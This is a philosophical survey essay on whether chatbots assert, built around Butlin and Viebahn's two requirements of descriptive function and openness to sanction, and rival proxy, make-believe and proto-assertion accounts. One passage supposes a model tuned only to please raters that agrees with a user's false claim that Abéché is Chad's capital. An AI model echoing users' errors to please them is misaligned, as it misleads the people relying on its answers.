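# Do chatbots make assertions? Butlin and Viebahn's "AI Assertion" and its rivals

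## What assertion is, and what Butlin and Viebahn ask

Someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Chad, and the screen shows the sentence "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad." The sentence is true, and the person may have learned something from it, but it is unclear whether anyone has made a claim and, if so, who. A teacher who gave the same answer would have made a claim, and a pupil could ask how the teacher knew, or complain later if the answer turned out to be wrong.

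In *AI assertion*, the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn (2025) argue that the language models they examine do not assert. In their view, a system can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. They argue that models trained only to predict text don't meet the first condition, and that models trained further for accuracy may meet it but don't meet the second.

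PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists "AI Assertion" under 2023. The journal *Ergo* accepted it on 22 April 2024 and published it on 6 August 2025, as article 37 of volume 12. Its verdict on particular models therefore concerns systems from early 2024 at the latest, and extending it to newer ones requires further argument. Later writers cite the paper as a source of doubt. Jülich (2026) does so in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, which proposes that chatbots should answer yes or no on high-stakes public matters only when they can show grounds open to challenge. This proposal does not depend on whether the chatbot asserts.

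### Asserting, uttering and informing

A speech act is something a person does by saying something, such as stating, asking, promising or ordering. Assertion is the speech act of stating that something is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* entry illustrates the differences with a fridge. A speaker would typically use "There is beer in the fridge" to assert, "Is there a beer in the fridge?" to ask, and "Put a beer in the fridge!" to give an order or make a request. Philosophers say these utterances differ in force. J. L. Austin, who founded the general theory of speech acts, separated the act a speaker performs in saying something from its effects on a hearer, such as convincing or frightening them. So if a chatbot convinces a user of something, that effect alone does not show that the chatbot asserted anything.

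A speaker can utter a declarative sentence without asserting it. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point out that a person can say "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to practise pronunciation or to test a microphone. An actor who says "I'm in the biology department" on stage is not claiming to be there. The logician Gottlob Frege noticed that a sentence can also go unasserted when it is part of a longer one. Someone who asserts "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" says the words "it is raining" without asserting them.

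Truth does not determine whether a sentence has been asserted either. Williams and Bayne imagine ants that happen to spell out the sentence about N'Djamena in the sand. The sentence is true, but nobody has asserted it. Lies and honest mistakes, however, are assertions even when they are false.

Conveying information is not enough for assertion either. People can learn the temperature from a thermometer and rely on its reading as they would on a friend's report. Still, most people would not describe the thermometer as claiming anything, and if the reading is wrong, they repair or replace the instrument. Theories of assertion disagree about what a speaker adds to a true and informative sentence.

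### Four families of theory

One family of theories explains assertion by its norms, which are rules for judging assertions. Williamson (1996), in *Knowing and asserting*, looked for rules that make assertion the act it is, as the rules of a game make its moves possible. His rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, is "One must: assert p only if one knows p." Part of the evidence comes from lotteries. Suppose a draw has taken place and a speaker knows only the odds. It seems wrong for the speaker to tell a ticket holder flatly "Your ticket did not win", however many tickets there were. The rule explains why this seems wrong, since the speaker does not know that the ticket lost.

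Critics find the knowledge rule too strict and propose weaker rules, on which speakers must assert only what is true, only what they have justification for, or only what they believe. In a standard case against Williamson, a person reads 4.35 from a café clock that has been stuck there for days, and by luck it is 4.35. If asked the time, the person seems to act properly in answering "4.35", despite not knowing it. Experiments on ordinary speakers have conflicted. John Turri's studies supported rules that require truth, and the knowledge rule in particular, while later work by Markus Kneer and by Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel supported justification. Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann traced part of the conflict to Turri's use of the word "should", which participants took to be about what would serve the speaker's aims rather than what the speaker was obliged to do.

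On this view, an utterance is an assertion if it is subject to the rule, so a liar who breaks the rule still asserts. How often a chatbot is right or wrong therefore does not determine whether it makes assertions. The choice among these rules matters less than whether a machine can be bound by one at all. Some philosophers think that being bound requires understanding the rule or intentionally committing to it, while Butlin and Viebahn think it requires being open to sanction.

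A language model could expect speakers to follow a rule without any norm applying to its own outputs. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) bears on what models expect of speakers. It compared models' interpretations of a fictional speaker called Robin with four candidate speakers, across 12 situations and four possible utterances. The interpretations best fit a speaker who asserts only what she believes, but the candidates did not include a speaker bound by the knowledge rule.

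A second family of theories treats assertion as commitment. For Robert Brandom, someone who asserts that N'Djamena is the capital of Chad entitles others to claim it too and takes on an obligation to justify it if challenged. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, contrasts this with C. S. Peirce's older view, on which the speaker accepts a penalty if the claim proves false, usually some loss of their reputation for truthfulness.

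Shapiro uses an example to show that a speaker can accept a penalty for being wrong without taking on a duty to give reasons. A detective declares, "I'll eat my hat if it turns out Smith isn't guilty." If someone asks the detective for reasons, "Just wait and you'll see" is not obviously an improper reply. People who assert something normally owe more than that, so Shapiro judges Brandom's version the more defensible. Butlin and Viebahn's requirement of sanction looks closer to Peirce's version, since it concerns what the speaker stands to lose.

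On a commitment view, a machine might not need a mind much like ours to make assertions. Shapiro stresses that the commitment is a standing within a social practice, not a mental state or a disposition to behave in some way. A chatbot would therefore not have to pass a test of inner belief, but it would have to be obliged to give reasons, not just reliably supply them on request. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, adds that commitment alone is not enough, because the speaker must acquire it by explicitly presenting a proposition as true.

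Accounts built on belief and intention ask the most of a machine. Their best-known source is Paul Grice's 1957 article "Meaning". Grice did not define assertion there, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts his analysis into a definition with three conditions:

- The speaker intends the utterance to make the hearer believe that p.
- The speaker intends the hearer to recognise that intention.
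- The speaker intends the hearer to believe that p at least partly because of it.

A chatbot would then need intentions about what its user believes and recognises. On simpler versions, an assertion expresses a belief, or at least only something capable of belief can assert. Bernard Williams applied this idea to machines in 1973, in a passage that Williams and Bayne quote. He would put a machine's "assertion" in heavy scare-quotes, because he thought asserting was tied to deciding whether to say what one believes.

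The full Gricean definition is probably too strict even for people. Someone who keeps repeating a denial with no hope of convincing anyone has surely asserted something, even though they don't intend to produce belief. So a chatbot's failure to meet Grice's conditions is weak evidence that it doesn't make assertions. Butlin and Viebahn's two requirements mention neither belief nor intention.

The last family of accounts explains assertion by its function. Graham (2019), in *The Function of Assertion and Social Norms*, argues that the proper function of assertion is to induce true belief in hearers. A proper function is an effect that benefits the system in which it occurs and explains why the thing producing it persists. For example, hearts persist because pumping blood keeps animals alive. On Graham's account, assertion persists because hearers benefit from true information. If assertions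 never provided it, hearers would stop forming beliefs in response, and speakers, who want to influence those beliefs, would have no reason to keep asserting. Graham concludes only that assertions must be true often enough to keep hearers listening, which is weaker than saying that most of them must be true.

A machine's outputs would have this function only if people kept making or using the machine because its outputs had given them true beliefs. That could happen whatever went on inside it. But Graham finds the same function in the waggle dance, which honeybees use to direct their hive mates to food. If bees do not assert, then having the function is not sufficient for assertion. Butlin and Viebahn also require sanction, a requirement they derive from the idea that assertion is a social practice governed by norms.

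A chatbot could therefore come close to asserting on one theory and fall far short on another. Marsili, in the abstract of a talk at ArgLab, a Lisbon research laboratory, thinks this explains why people feel that language models assert in one sense but not in another. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), predict that philosophers who try to apply the existing theories to AI will find them too closely modelled on human beings, and will be able to abstract a notion of assertion that fits machines. Williams and Bayne reply that Cappelen and Dever neither construct this revised theory nor show that it would be better than the existing ones. Until someone does, the prediction gives little reason to set the existing theories aside.

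### Base models and fine-tuning

Butlin and Viebahn reach different verdicts on two kinds of language model, which differ in their training. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that developers first train a model on an enormous collection of text to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Given "The capital of Chad is", it may well produce "N'Djamena" because that is a likely continuation, and it will continue a fairy tale by the same process.

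Fine-tuning is further training that makes some kinds of output more likely. To turn a base model into a chatbot, developers usually train it on examples of good responses and then on human rankings of its answers. Some fine-tuning aims specifically at accuracy. Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022) describes a dialogue model trained on annotated conversations to call an information retrieval system, so that its responses would be better grounded in sources. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) used human feedback to make a system called Sparrow more helpful, correct and harmless.

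Even if a chatbot is trained to predict words, it doesn't follow that it cannot make assertions. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy. It overlooks fine-tuning, which optimises the model for something other than prediction, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Rejecting the inference does not show that chatbots do make assertions.

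### Reasons for taking chatbot assertion seriously

Williams and Bayne make the positive case for the thesis that chatbots are the kind of thing that can assert, and that some of their current output counts as assertion. They conclude that chatbots assert only in part, but they think the full thesis shouldn't simply be dismissed as naive anthropomorphism.

They begin with the fact that chatbots are informative, and arguably have the function of informing. People use chatbots as they do only because the outputs are informative often enough, which helps explain why chatbots continue to exist. This reasoning resembles Graham's account of why assertion persists. They also draw on Butlin and Viebahn, who allow that suitable fine-tuning may give a model's outputs a descriptive function. The sceptics and the more sympathetic writers largely agree on this point.

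Another reason is that chatbots seem to switch between modes. Besides apparently stating things, they ask questions, recommend, warn, quote and play along with a pretence. Researchers worry about "hallucination", in which a model presents a falsehood as fact, but they worry much less about false sentences in a fictional story that a user has requested. They are assuming that some outputs present things as facts and others do not. This is good evidence that people sort chatbot outputs by force. It is harder to establish whether the outputs really have force, since people sort the lines of characters in a play in the same way, and Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that users engage in a related kind of make-believe.

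The remaining reason is how chatbots behave after their first answer. When adults assert something, others expect them to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain their grounds, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and retract it if it proves unsupported. Williams and Bayne judged in 2024 that advanced chatbots already did all of this to an impressive degree, though far from perfectly. Thermometers, clocks and recorded messages do none of it. Williams and Bayne also did not think that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, gave any serious reason to speak of assertion.

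A chatbot that withdraws a false answer as soon as the user objects is doing what a committed speaker ought to do. Butlin and Viebahn do not infer from this that chatbots are speakers. On the commitment theories, that inference would be hasty, because a human speaker who has to withdraw a claim usually loses some credibility and has reason to mind. Butlin and Viebahn deny that the same is true of the chatbot.

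## The two requirements: a descriptive function and openness to sanction

In steps, Butlin and Viebahn's argument runs:

1. An entity can assert only if it produces outputs that have the function of describing how things are.
2. An entity can assert only if the agents it interacts with can sanction it.
3. The outputs of base models do not have the function of describing.
4. Models fine-tuned for "groundedness" or "correctness" may produce outputs with that function, but the agents they interact with cannot sanction them.
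5. Therefore neither base models nor models fine-tuned in these ways can assert.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Both requirements are necessary for assertion. The argument would not apply to a system that met both, though such a system might still fail to assert for some other reason.

### How training gives an output a function

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, explain functions by their history, as Graham does, and apply the idea to language models. Training keeps the internal states that do well by some standard, and that standard helps to determine their function. A thing can sometimes fail to perform its function. For example, cells in the visual cortex whose function is to detect edges may fire when no edge is there, as in some optical illusions. Likewise, a model's outputs may have the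 function of being accurate even if some of them are false.

Suppose three models each produce the sentence "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad". One is a base model, such as Google's LaMDA before fine-tuning. Google Research had this version generate 16 candidate responses at each turn and return the one with the best score for likelihood and length. If most of the training text had named the wrong city, naming that city would have been the better output by the standard of the model's training. Williams and Bayne report Butlin and Viebahn's view that the outputs of a base model might function merely to be statistically probable.

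Another model has had further training for accuracy, as LaMDA later did when it learned to imitate crowdworkers who looked up factual claims. Google Research measured the "groundedness" of its responses, defined as the percentage of responses making claims about the external world that authoritative sources can support. Responses such as "That's a great idea" are not counted. Naming the wrong city fails this standard, however often people make the same mistake online. Google Research also found that making the model larger improved groundedness less than the general quality of conversation, so sounding plausible and being accurate seem to be different targets.

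A grounded response can still be false, since it can repeat an error in its source. That is a reason to keep the "may" in the fourth premise.

The last model's developers tuned it only to please raters, who never look anything up. It produces the sentence about N'Djamena because raters like confident answers. If a user insists that the capital is Abéché, another city in Chad, and raters prefer answers that agree with the user, then "You're right, it's Abéché" is the kind of answer that training selected for. This model's outputs have the function of pleasing people, and they are true only when the true answer happens to please them. If the raters checked an atlas before choosing, the function would shift towards describing. Coelho Mollo and Millière accordingly tie the clearest cases to tuning with accuracy as an explicit criterion, though they think that even training for helpfulness arguably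 involves the world, because advice helps only if it works.

### Do all base models fail?

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone can sometimes create functions that involve the world. The same fact can be put into words in many ways. A model could memorise all these sentences, but representing the fact and using it to predict them is more efficient, so training favours internal states that track facts.

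Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers nevertheless found internal states that encoded whether a square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they altered the state for one square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, so the model was evidently using these states to predict moves.

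A base model might similarly have a state that tracks which city is the capital of Chad, because this would help it continue encyclopedia entries, travel guides and news reports. But the same state could help it continue a novel, or a quiz that lists the right answer among three wrong ones. So the state may have the function of representing the capital, while the sentence the model produces has only the function of continuing the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière are mainly concerned with whether a model's states and outputs have meaning of their own, and they explicitly leave open whether models perform linguistic acts. An output can have meaning without being an assertion, just as an actor's lines have meaning even though the actor isn't asserting them.

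They allow that a model trained on prediction could acquire the further function of producing accurate descriptions, which would make the third premise false in that case. They expect this only in limited domains, because most writing lacks the fixed pieces and strict rules of a game like Othello. The premise is therefore doubtful if it covers every base model and every subject, but reasonable as a claim about what base models usually produce. Even if it were false in every case, base models would still have to meet the sanction requirement to make assertions.

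Coelho Mollo and Millière quote a different worry from the philosopher Grindrod, who finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" like fine-tuning should make the difference between meaning and its absence when base models are already so impressive. They reply that impressive performance and meaning are separate, and that many simple organisms have internal states with meaning. This reply works equally well for Butlin and Viebahn, who never say that fine-tuning explains why chatbots are fluent.

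Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that has only been pre-trained but, by coincidence, has exactly the same parameters as a fine-tuned one. In their view, it lacks the functions that fine-tuning gave the other model, although the two would respond identically to everything. If the descriptive function required for assertion depends on a model's history in this way, two chatbots that no user could tell apart might differ in whether they can assert. People who explain assertion by what hearers may demand of a speaker will find that hard to accept.

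### Why a norm would need sanctions

If a norm governs assertion, something must put that norm in force for a particular speaker. Williams and Bayne quote the philosopher Peter Pagin, who compares assertion to chess: nobody can assert unless the norm of assertion is in force, just as nobody can play chess unless the rules of chess are. Judging something for accuracy isn't enough to put a norm in force for it, since people judge a clock by whether it shows the right time, but a slow clock has not broken a rule.

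Sanctions offer an answer, because they are what others do when someone breaks a rule. The linguist Schlangen (2025) made a similar point about commitment in a keynote lecture: "If it cannot have consequences when broken, it's not a commitment." He had in mind consequences ranging from mild annoyance to a loss of freedom. Butlin and Viebahn's sanction, a loss of credibility, is near the mild end.

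The commitment theories suggest an alternative. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) defends a version on which people confer a place in a normative practice as they keep track of who has committed to what. If that is right, Butlin and Viebahn are wrong to focus on what a chatbot is capable of. But people cannot confer every status on everything. If a club listed a cat as a member, the cat would still owe no membership fee. *Asymmetric Communication* also denies that accountability can be transferred to machines, so it gives little support to the view that chatbots make assertions.

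### Three conditions, two chatbots and a thermometer

What does it take to be open to sanction? Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, quotes Butlin and Viebahn's three conditions:

- Those who deal with the speaker keep track of the speaker's credibility.
- The speaker is sensitive to this.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

They apply these conditions to LaMDA and to DeepMind's Sparrow. People could keep track of either system's record. Users can notice how often a chatbot is right and whether its answers are consistent, and trust it more or less as a result.

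Sensitivity is less straightforward. Williams and Bayne report that Butlin and Viebahn think some chatbots might meet this condition because human judgements of credibility shape them during fine-tuning. Sparrow's training included such judgements. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Research helps AI chatbots be more truthful and less hateful*, annotators chose the best of several responses and noted whether it was plausible, whether Sparrow should have searched the web first and, if it had searched, whether the result supported the response. The developers used these ratings to fine-tune a separate model that judged between responses.

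However, the people who rate a chatbot's answers are usually not the people who later rely on them. A user who catches a chatbot in a mistake about Chad may stop trusting it, but that loss of trust does not normally change the model unless its developer trains on the conversation. The chatbot may apologise and correct itself, then make the same mistake with the next user. So even this condition holds only indirectly, and Butlin and Viebahn are generous to treat it as met.

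Butlin and Viebahn rest their verdict on openness to sanction. People may rate LaMDA's or Sparrow's answers poorly and send the system feedback, but in the passage Löhr quotes, they write that "there is no sense in which this is bad for the systems", because the systems have no interests. Google might lose customers over LaMDA's mistakes, but that would harm Google rather than LaMDA.

Butlin and Viebahn use an imaginary thermometer to show why the condition is needed. It has a button that people press when a reading is wrong, and after a certain number of presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. In effect, people keep track of its credibility, and it is sensitive to what they record. Its readings also have the function of describing the temperature. Yet it seems implausible that the thermometer asserts anything, or that pressing the button is a sanction. Butlin and Viebahn say this is because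 the thermometer has no interests.

The thermometer example is good evidence that tracking and sensitivity are not enough for assertion. It is weaker evidence that assertion also requires interests, because the thermometer lacks so much else. Williams and Bayne point out that it cannot defend or explain its readings, does not switch between stating and other uses of language, and has no real understanding of what it displays. They think that adding these features would make it less obvious that the device falls wholly outside assertion. They also think that the conditions on sanction can be met to different degrees. A fairer test would compare two systems that can both converse, explain and retract, only one of which has interests. A modern chatbot is close to being the one without interests, but people's intuitions about chatbots are what is in dispute.

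### Does the speaker have to have something to lose?

Correcting something is not enough to sanction it, even if its behaviour changes. Engineers speak of rewarding and penalising a model in training, and the training does change the model, but that change alone does not amount to a sanction. An editor who fixes a misprint in an atlas changes what the next reader will see but does not punish the atlas. Sanctions work by giving people a reason to be careful before they speak, such as the expectation of losing credibility. Recalibrating a thermometer changes its readings without giving it any such reason.

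This supports Butlin and Viebahn's use of the word "sanction", but it leaves open why assertion should need sanctions in their sense. Hearers want reliable speakers, and if feedback made a machine as reliable as a careful person, they would have what they wanted from the practice, whether or not mistakes were bad for the machine. On Graham's account, for example, the speaker's discomfort contributes to the benefit that keeps assertion going only as a means. Butlin and Viebahn can answer that a practice that needs only reliability would have to include the recalibrating thermometer. That answer is reasonable, but it makes their argument depend again on one imagined case.

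Human speakers who have nothing to lose look like counterexamples to the sanction requirement. In two illustrations not taken from the literature, someone uses a throwaway account to post "The bridge on Mill Road is closed" and never logs in again, and a man with minutes to live tells a nurse that he, not his brother, took the money. Both have plainly asserted something, and it is hard to see how a loss of credibility would harm them.

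These cases do not refute the requirement, however, because a speaker need only be *capable* of being sanctioned. The person who posted about the bridge avoided a sanction on this occasion, but losing credibility can still be bad for them. The dying man may care a great deal about being believed. By contrast, according to Butlin and Viebahn, nothing is ever good or bad for LaMDA.

If, as this defence allows, a speaker can assert without facing any sanction for the particular utterance, then the threat of sanction does not explain why the norm applies to that utterance. The explanation has to be that the speaker is the right kind of being, and the requirement then becomes largely a test of whether the speaker has interests at all. Young children are a harder case because they have interests, but Williams and Bayne say that there is no robust sense in which losing credibility is bad for them.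 Anyone who thinks that a three-year-old can assert must either find some way in which not being believed is bad for the child or give up the requirement.

### Evidence about interests in current models

Butlin and Viebahn offer no full account of interests, but they suggest that to have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious or to have "cared about some properties of itself or its environment" (quoted in Williams and Bayne). They saw little reason to think that the chatbots of the time met either condition. Since this is a claim about particular systems, later evidence could overturn it.

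Some of that evidence comes from Eleos AI, which Butlin runs with fellow philosopher Rob Long. Eleos carried out part of the welfare assessment of the Claude 4 models that Anthropic published in May 2025. *Philosophers and Anthropic's Claude*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes the main findings. Claude avoided tasks that could contribute to harm, but preferred more than 90% of tasks with a positive or neutral impact to opting out. When it could end conversations, it did so in a pattern consistent with the preferences it had stated and shown elsewhere. It also expressed "apparent distress" when users persisted in harmful behaviour. The assessors called its aversion to facilitating harm "potentially welfare-relevant".

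These findings bear mainly on caring. We would expect a system that cared about something to make stable choices across different experiments, and such choices are stronger evidence than a single statement such as "I would rather not". But we would also expect them from successful training. The same post quotes Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character, as saying that the aim is for Claude to behave as one would ideally want anyone in its position to behave. A model trained towards that aim would avoid harm and object to abuse whether or not anything mattered to it. A preference produced by training is not necessarily fake, since people also acquire many of their concerns from their upbringing. But because of the training, the behaviour alone cannot show whether the model has interests.

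None of the quoted findings is about credibility, either. Butlin and Viebahn require that losing credibility be bad for the speaker, and a system might have interests that its reputation does not affect. But if Claude really cared about preventing harm, it might be bad for Claude if users stopped believing its warnings. Claude could then meet the condition without any special concern for its reputation.

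The evidence about consciousness is even less decisive. The assessment found that Claude usually expressed uncertainty about whether it was conscious, but this finding only describes what Claude writes. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that neither experts nor society at large know whether AI systems are conscious, and that this is unlikely to change soon. Such uncertainty does not show that any chatbot has interests, but it makes the flat claim that nothing can be good or bad for such systems too strong to extend from LaMDA and Sparrow to current models. For current models, the argument supports the weaker conclusion that nobody has yet given good reason to think they can be sanctioned.

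Butlin's other work takes a similarly open position. The abstract of a report he co-wrote, listed on PhilPeople, says there is a "realistic possibility" that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and so have interests of their own. Another of his abstracts says it is not obvious that agents built from language models are agents at all, because they choose their outputs by querying a language model.

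Another paper on his list raises a question that the three conditions leave open: which of the things associated with a language model, if any, should count as a mind. The candidates include a single running instance and a persona the model takes on. Sanction requires that a loss of credibility be bad for whoever loses it. When a chatbot gets the capital of Chad wrong, users think less of the product, which is having many other conversations at the same time. If anything in the system has interests, it might be something that exists only within one of those conversations, and the product's reputation might make no difference to it.

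## Rival accounts of what chatbots do when they seem to assert

Even if nobody can sanction a chatbot, people may be able to sanction a person or organisation behind it. When a spokesperson announces a merger, the company is making the claim, and people blame the company if it turns out to be false. Some philosophers think machines can speak for people and organisations in much the same way.

### Proxy assertion

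A proxy assertion is an assertion that one party, the principal, makes through another. Philip Nickel applied the idea to machines in 2013. In his example, which Williams and Bayne retell, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour. The girl speaks, but the father is the one making the request, and he is responsible for what she says. Nickel thinks responsibility for machine speech likewise lies with people or companies, "or with nobody at all". On this view, a chatbot's answer can be a genuine claim even if the chatbot has no beliefs, intentions or interests.

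Green and Michel (2022) develop the idea in *What Might Machines Mean?* An official who says "The City Council approves the expenditure" is expressing the council's approval as its proxy, and may have voted against the expenditure. They argue that a proxy doesn't need the elaborate intentions Grice described, as long as what it says stays within the commitments of whoever it speaks for.

Green and Michel imagine two machines that enforce traffic law in a German district. Traffic I is a system of cameras that automatically sends speeding drivers a letter saying they owe 50 euros. RobotCop is a mobile robot that stops drivers, asks about their circumstances, and either warns them or fines them up to 20 euros. Green and Michel conclude that RobotCop can assert on behalf of the police. They doubt that Traffic I asserts anything, because it has no objectives, by which they mean internal representations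 of how the world should be changed. In their view, its letter merely signals that the driver owes money, much as a tree frog's bright skin signals that the frog is poisonous.

This distinction is hard to reconcile with their argument. One of their premises is that a machine performs a speech act whenever it signals as a proxy and stays within its principal's commitments, and Traffic I does both. So either Traffic I asserts on the district's behalf, or a machine proxy must also have objectives, in which case the account no longer avoids questions about machine minds. Arora's version of the proxy view accepts the first option. Williams and Bayne report that this version counts even talking clocks and thermometers as making proxy assertions.

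Butlin and Viebahn distinguish two kinds of proxy, and Williams and Bayne use the distinction to pose a dilemma for the proxy account. Someone who reads out another person's script only conveys that person's assertion. A press officer with latitude to interpret the principal's position also makes assertions about what the principal believes, and people can sanction the officer for getting it wrong. If a chatbot is like the script reader, the proxy account leaves out everything that distinguishes the chatbot from a recorded message. If it is like the press officer, it must itself qualify as an asserter, which the account was meant to avoid having to show.

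The first option is less damaging than Williams and Bayne suggest. A company could endorse in advance whatever its chatbot says about refunds, just as a manager can sign letters that an assistant drafted. The company would then be making the assertions, however cleverly the chatbot composed the sentences.

The more serious difficulty is that a general-purpose chatbot often has no clear principal. When a chatbot names the capital of Chad, its developer may never have considered the question, let alone endorsed the answer. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, contrast chatbots with older systems that turn data into text, such as automatic signs at railway stations. Engineers designed those systems so that each sentence would faithfully express the data. Nobody designs the form and content of a chatbot's sentences in this way, so the designers'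 intentions cannot explain what the sentences mean. Green and Michel's argument does not solve this problem, because it concerns machines that could be built and that work for a definite organisation.

Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions. This is consistent with their conclusion, because the person or company makes the assertion, not the system. The proxy account therefore conflicts with theirs only if it also treats the system as an asserter. Otherwise, it identifies a person or company as the asserter in some cases and does not explain the others.

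### Make-believe

Mallory's explanation needs no principal. On this view, chatbot outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe in which the user treats the chatbot as a character who can speak. Such a game can still teach people about the real world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is in the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where the town is. Similarly, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false, but a person can learn from it when to be at the cinema.

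Mallory argues that make-believe explains users' behaviour better than delusion does. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA, reported that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. He took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory replies that if she had really believed the program was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. More plausibly, she was like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death, and wanted privacy while she wrote about personal matters.

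This is a good reason to doubt that the secretary was deluded, but delusion and make-believe are not the only possibilities. A user who asks for a train time may have no opinion about whether anyone is speaking. If the words on the screen have their ordinary meanings anyway, as Stone and Stojnić argue, the user doesn't have to pretend anything to understand them.

Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism gives chatbots the same status as pocket calculators. Mallory does treat calculators as props in the same kind of game, and anticipates the complaint that this leaves nothing special about ChatGPT. Mallory replies that better technology produces more convincing characters, just as modern video-game characters are more convincing than Pac-Man without being any more real. Williams and Bayne think chatbots are closer to human speakers in substance as well as appearance.

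They cite some supporting evidence from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found patterns of activity in two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted this activity, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. But Mallory can accept such findings, because he separates what a network represents from whether its text means anything. The calculator objection shows that fictionalism leaves out a real difference between the machines, but it doesn't show that this difference makes a chatbot's outputs assertions.

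### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne propose a category between asserting and not asserting, which they call proto-assertion. A proto-assertion has only some of the features of assertion, or has them only in part. Suppose someone asks a toddler what she did today and she says "zoo!" She seems to be doing something like what her older brother does when he says that they went to the zoo, but it is unclear whether she understands enough, or has the right intentions, to assert it.

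Williams and Bayne think that chatbots, like toddlers, are proto-asserters, though with a different mix of features. A chatbot may partly understand "red" from the word's connections with other words, as a blind person can. It may have states that resemble beliefs, such as those Marks and Tegmark found. Its ability to reason about other people's minds is brittle at best, but children under three arguably lack the sophisticated form of this ability too. Williams and Bayne think it plausible that toddlers are closer than chatbots to full assertion.

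They also think that chatbots implicitly encode the norms of assertion, since chatbots largely conform to them. *Assertion and Belief* provides a test of this claim, using sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that such a sentence can be true but is absurd to assert, because a speaker who asserts that it is raining implies that they believe it. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is only reading the first part from a worksheet and adds the second as a comment.

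The 12 models in the study largely recognised both facts. When they reasoned before answering, the reading-aloud context raised their acceptance of these sentences by 53 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points for ordinary sentences. But the models' judgements about what a speaker might believe did not match their judgements about what they themselves could say in the same situations. Two of the model groups named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. They seem to have recalled a rule about a famous kind of sentence rather than worked out what assertion requires of a speaker. This shows some grasp of the norms, but less than one would hope to find in someone who takes part in the practice.

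Williams and Bayne interpret the conditions on sanction in the same graded way, so they see some chatbots' meeting two of the three as evidence of proto-assertion. The recalibrating thermometer meets the same two, but they do not count it as a proto-asserter, because it lacks most of the other features of assertion.

Williams and Bayne mostly give Butlin and Viebahn's result a new name rather than rebut it. They do not show that losing credibility is even slightly bad for a chatbot, and they agree that chatbots are not full asserters. If having interests is a strict requirement, other features cannot make up for not having them.

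As a description, the view improves on a simple yes or no, since it distinguishes the toddler from the thermometer. Green and Michel doubt that it makes sense to speak of performing a speech act "in part, or to some degree". Williams and Bayne can answer that the *capacity* to assert develops gradually, even if each assertion is all or nothing. But the new category matters only if it also affects how we should treat a proto-asserter, for instance whether hearers may demand reasons from it. Williams and Bayne define the category only by the speaker's features.

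### An argument from respect

Other philosophers deny that chatbots assert because chatbots lack the necessary beliefs or intentions. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, thinks that this leaves their opponents an easy way out. They can give up the word "assertion", call the outputs "quasi-assertions", and maintain that these pass on knowledge in the same way as human assertions do. Almotahari offers an argument designed to apply to quasi-assertions as well:

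1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect" for the other person.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Asserting requires the ability to transmit knowledge as the most successful human assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models cannot assert.

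Discursive respect is a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation, and to act accordingly. The first premise comes from Grice, who thought conversation depends on speakers trying to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear for each other's benefit.

Almotahari defends the second premise indirectly. If one person in a joint project shows respect and the other does not return it, the second is taking advantage of the first. So if chatbots had discursive respect for us, we would owe them discursive respect in return. But we plainly don't owe them that. If I walk away while you are mid-sentence, I owe you an apology or an explanation, whereas if I close a browser tab while a chatbot is answering, I owe it nothing. Almotahari suggests that this is because disrespect cannot harm a chatbot as it harms people, for example by making them feel small.

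In the fourth premise, Almotahari uses "assertion" in a technical sense, for speech that passes on knowledge as part of a shared inquiry. Liars still assert in this sense, because they exploit the same ability. Very young children may not, although in everyday speech it's fine to say they do. The fifth premise rests on the idea that joint activities succeed through cooperation. If I discover that a speaker didn't care about getting things right for me, I lose the usual justification for believing them, though I might still have other evidence that they were reliable.

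The second premise is the weakest. We may owe chatbots nothing only because they cannot be hurt. A chatbot could still be disposed to give weight to what a user wants to know and to answer accordingly. Almotahari would deny that this disposition is respect, because a state that plays the role of respect must also create an obligation to return it. But if respect requires vulnerability by definition, the fifth premise becomes hard to believe, since it is unclear why my learning something from a speaker should depend on whether the speaker can be hurt. Butlin and Viebahn have the same trouble explaining why a reliable speaker must also have something to lose.

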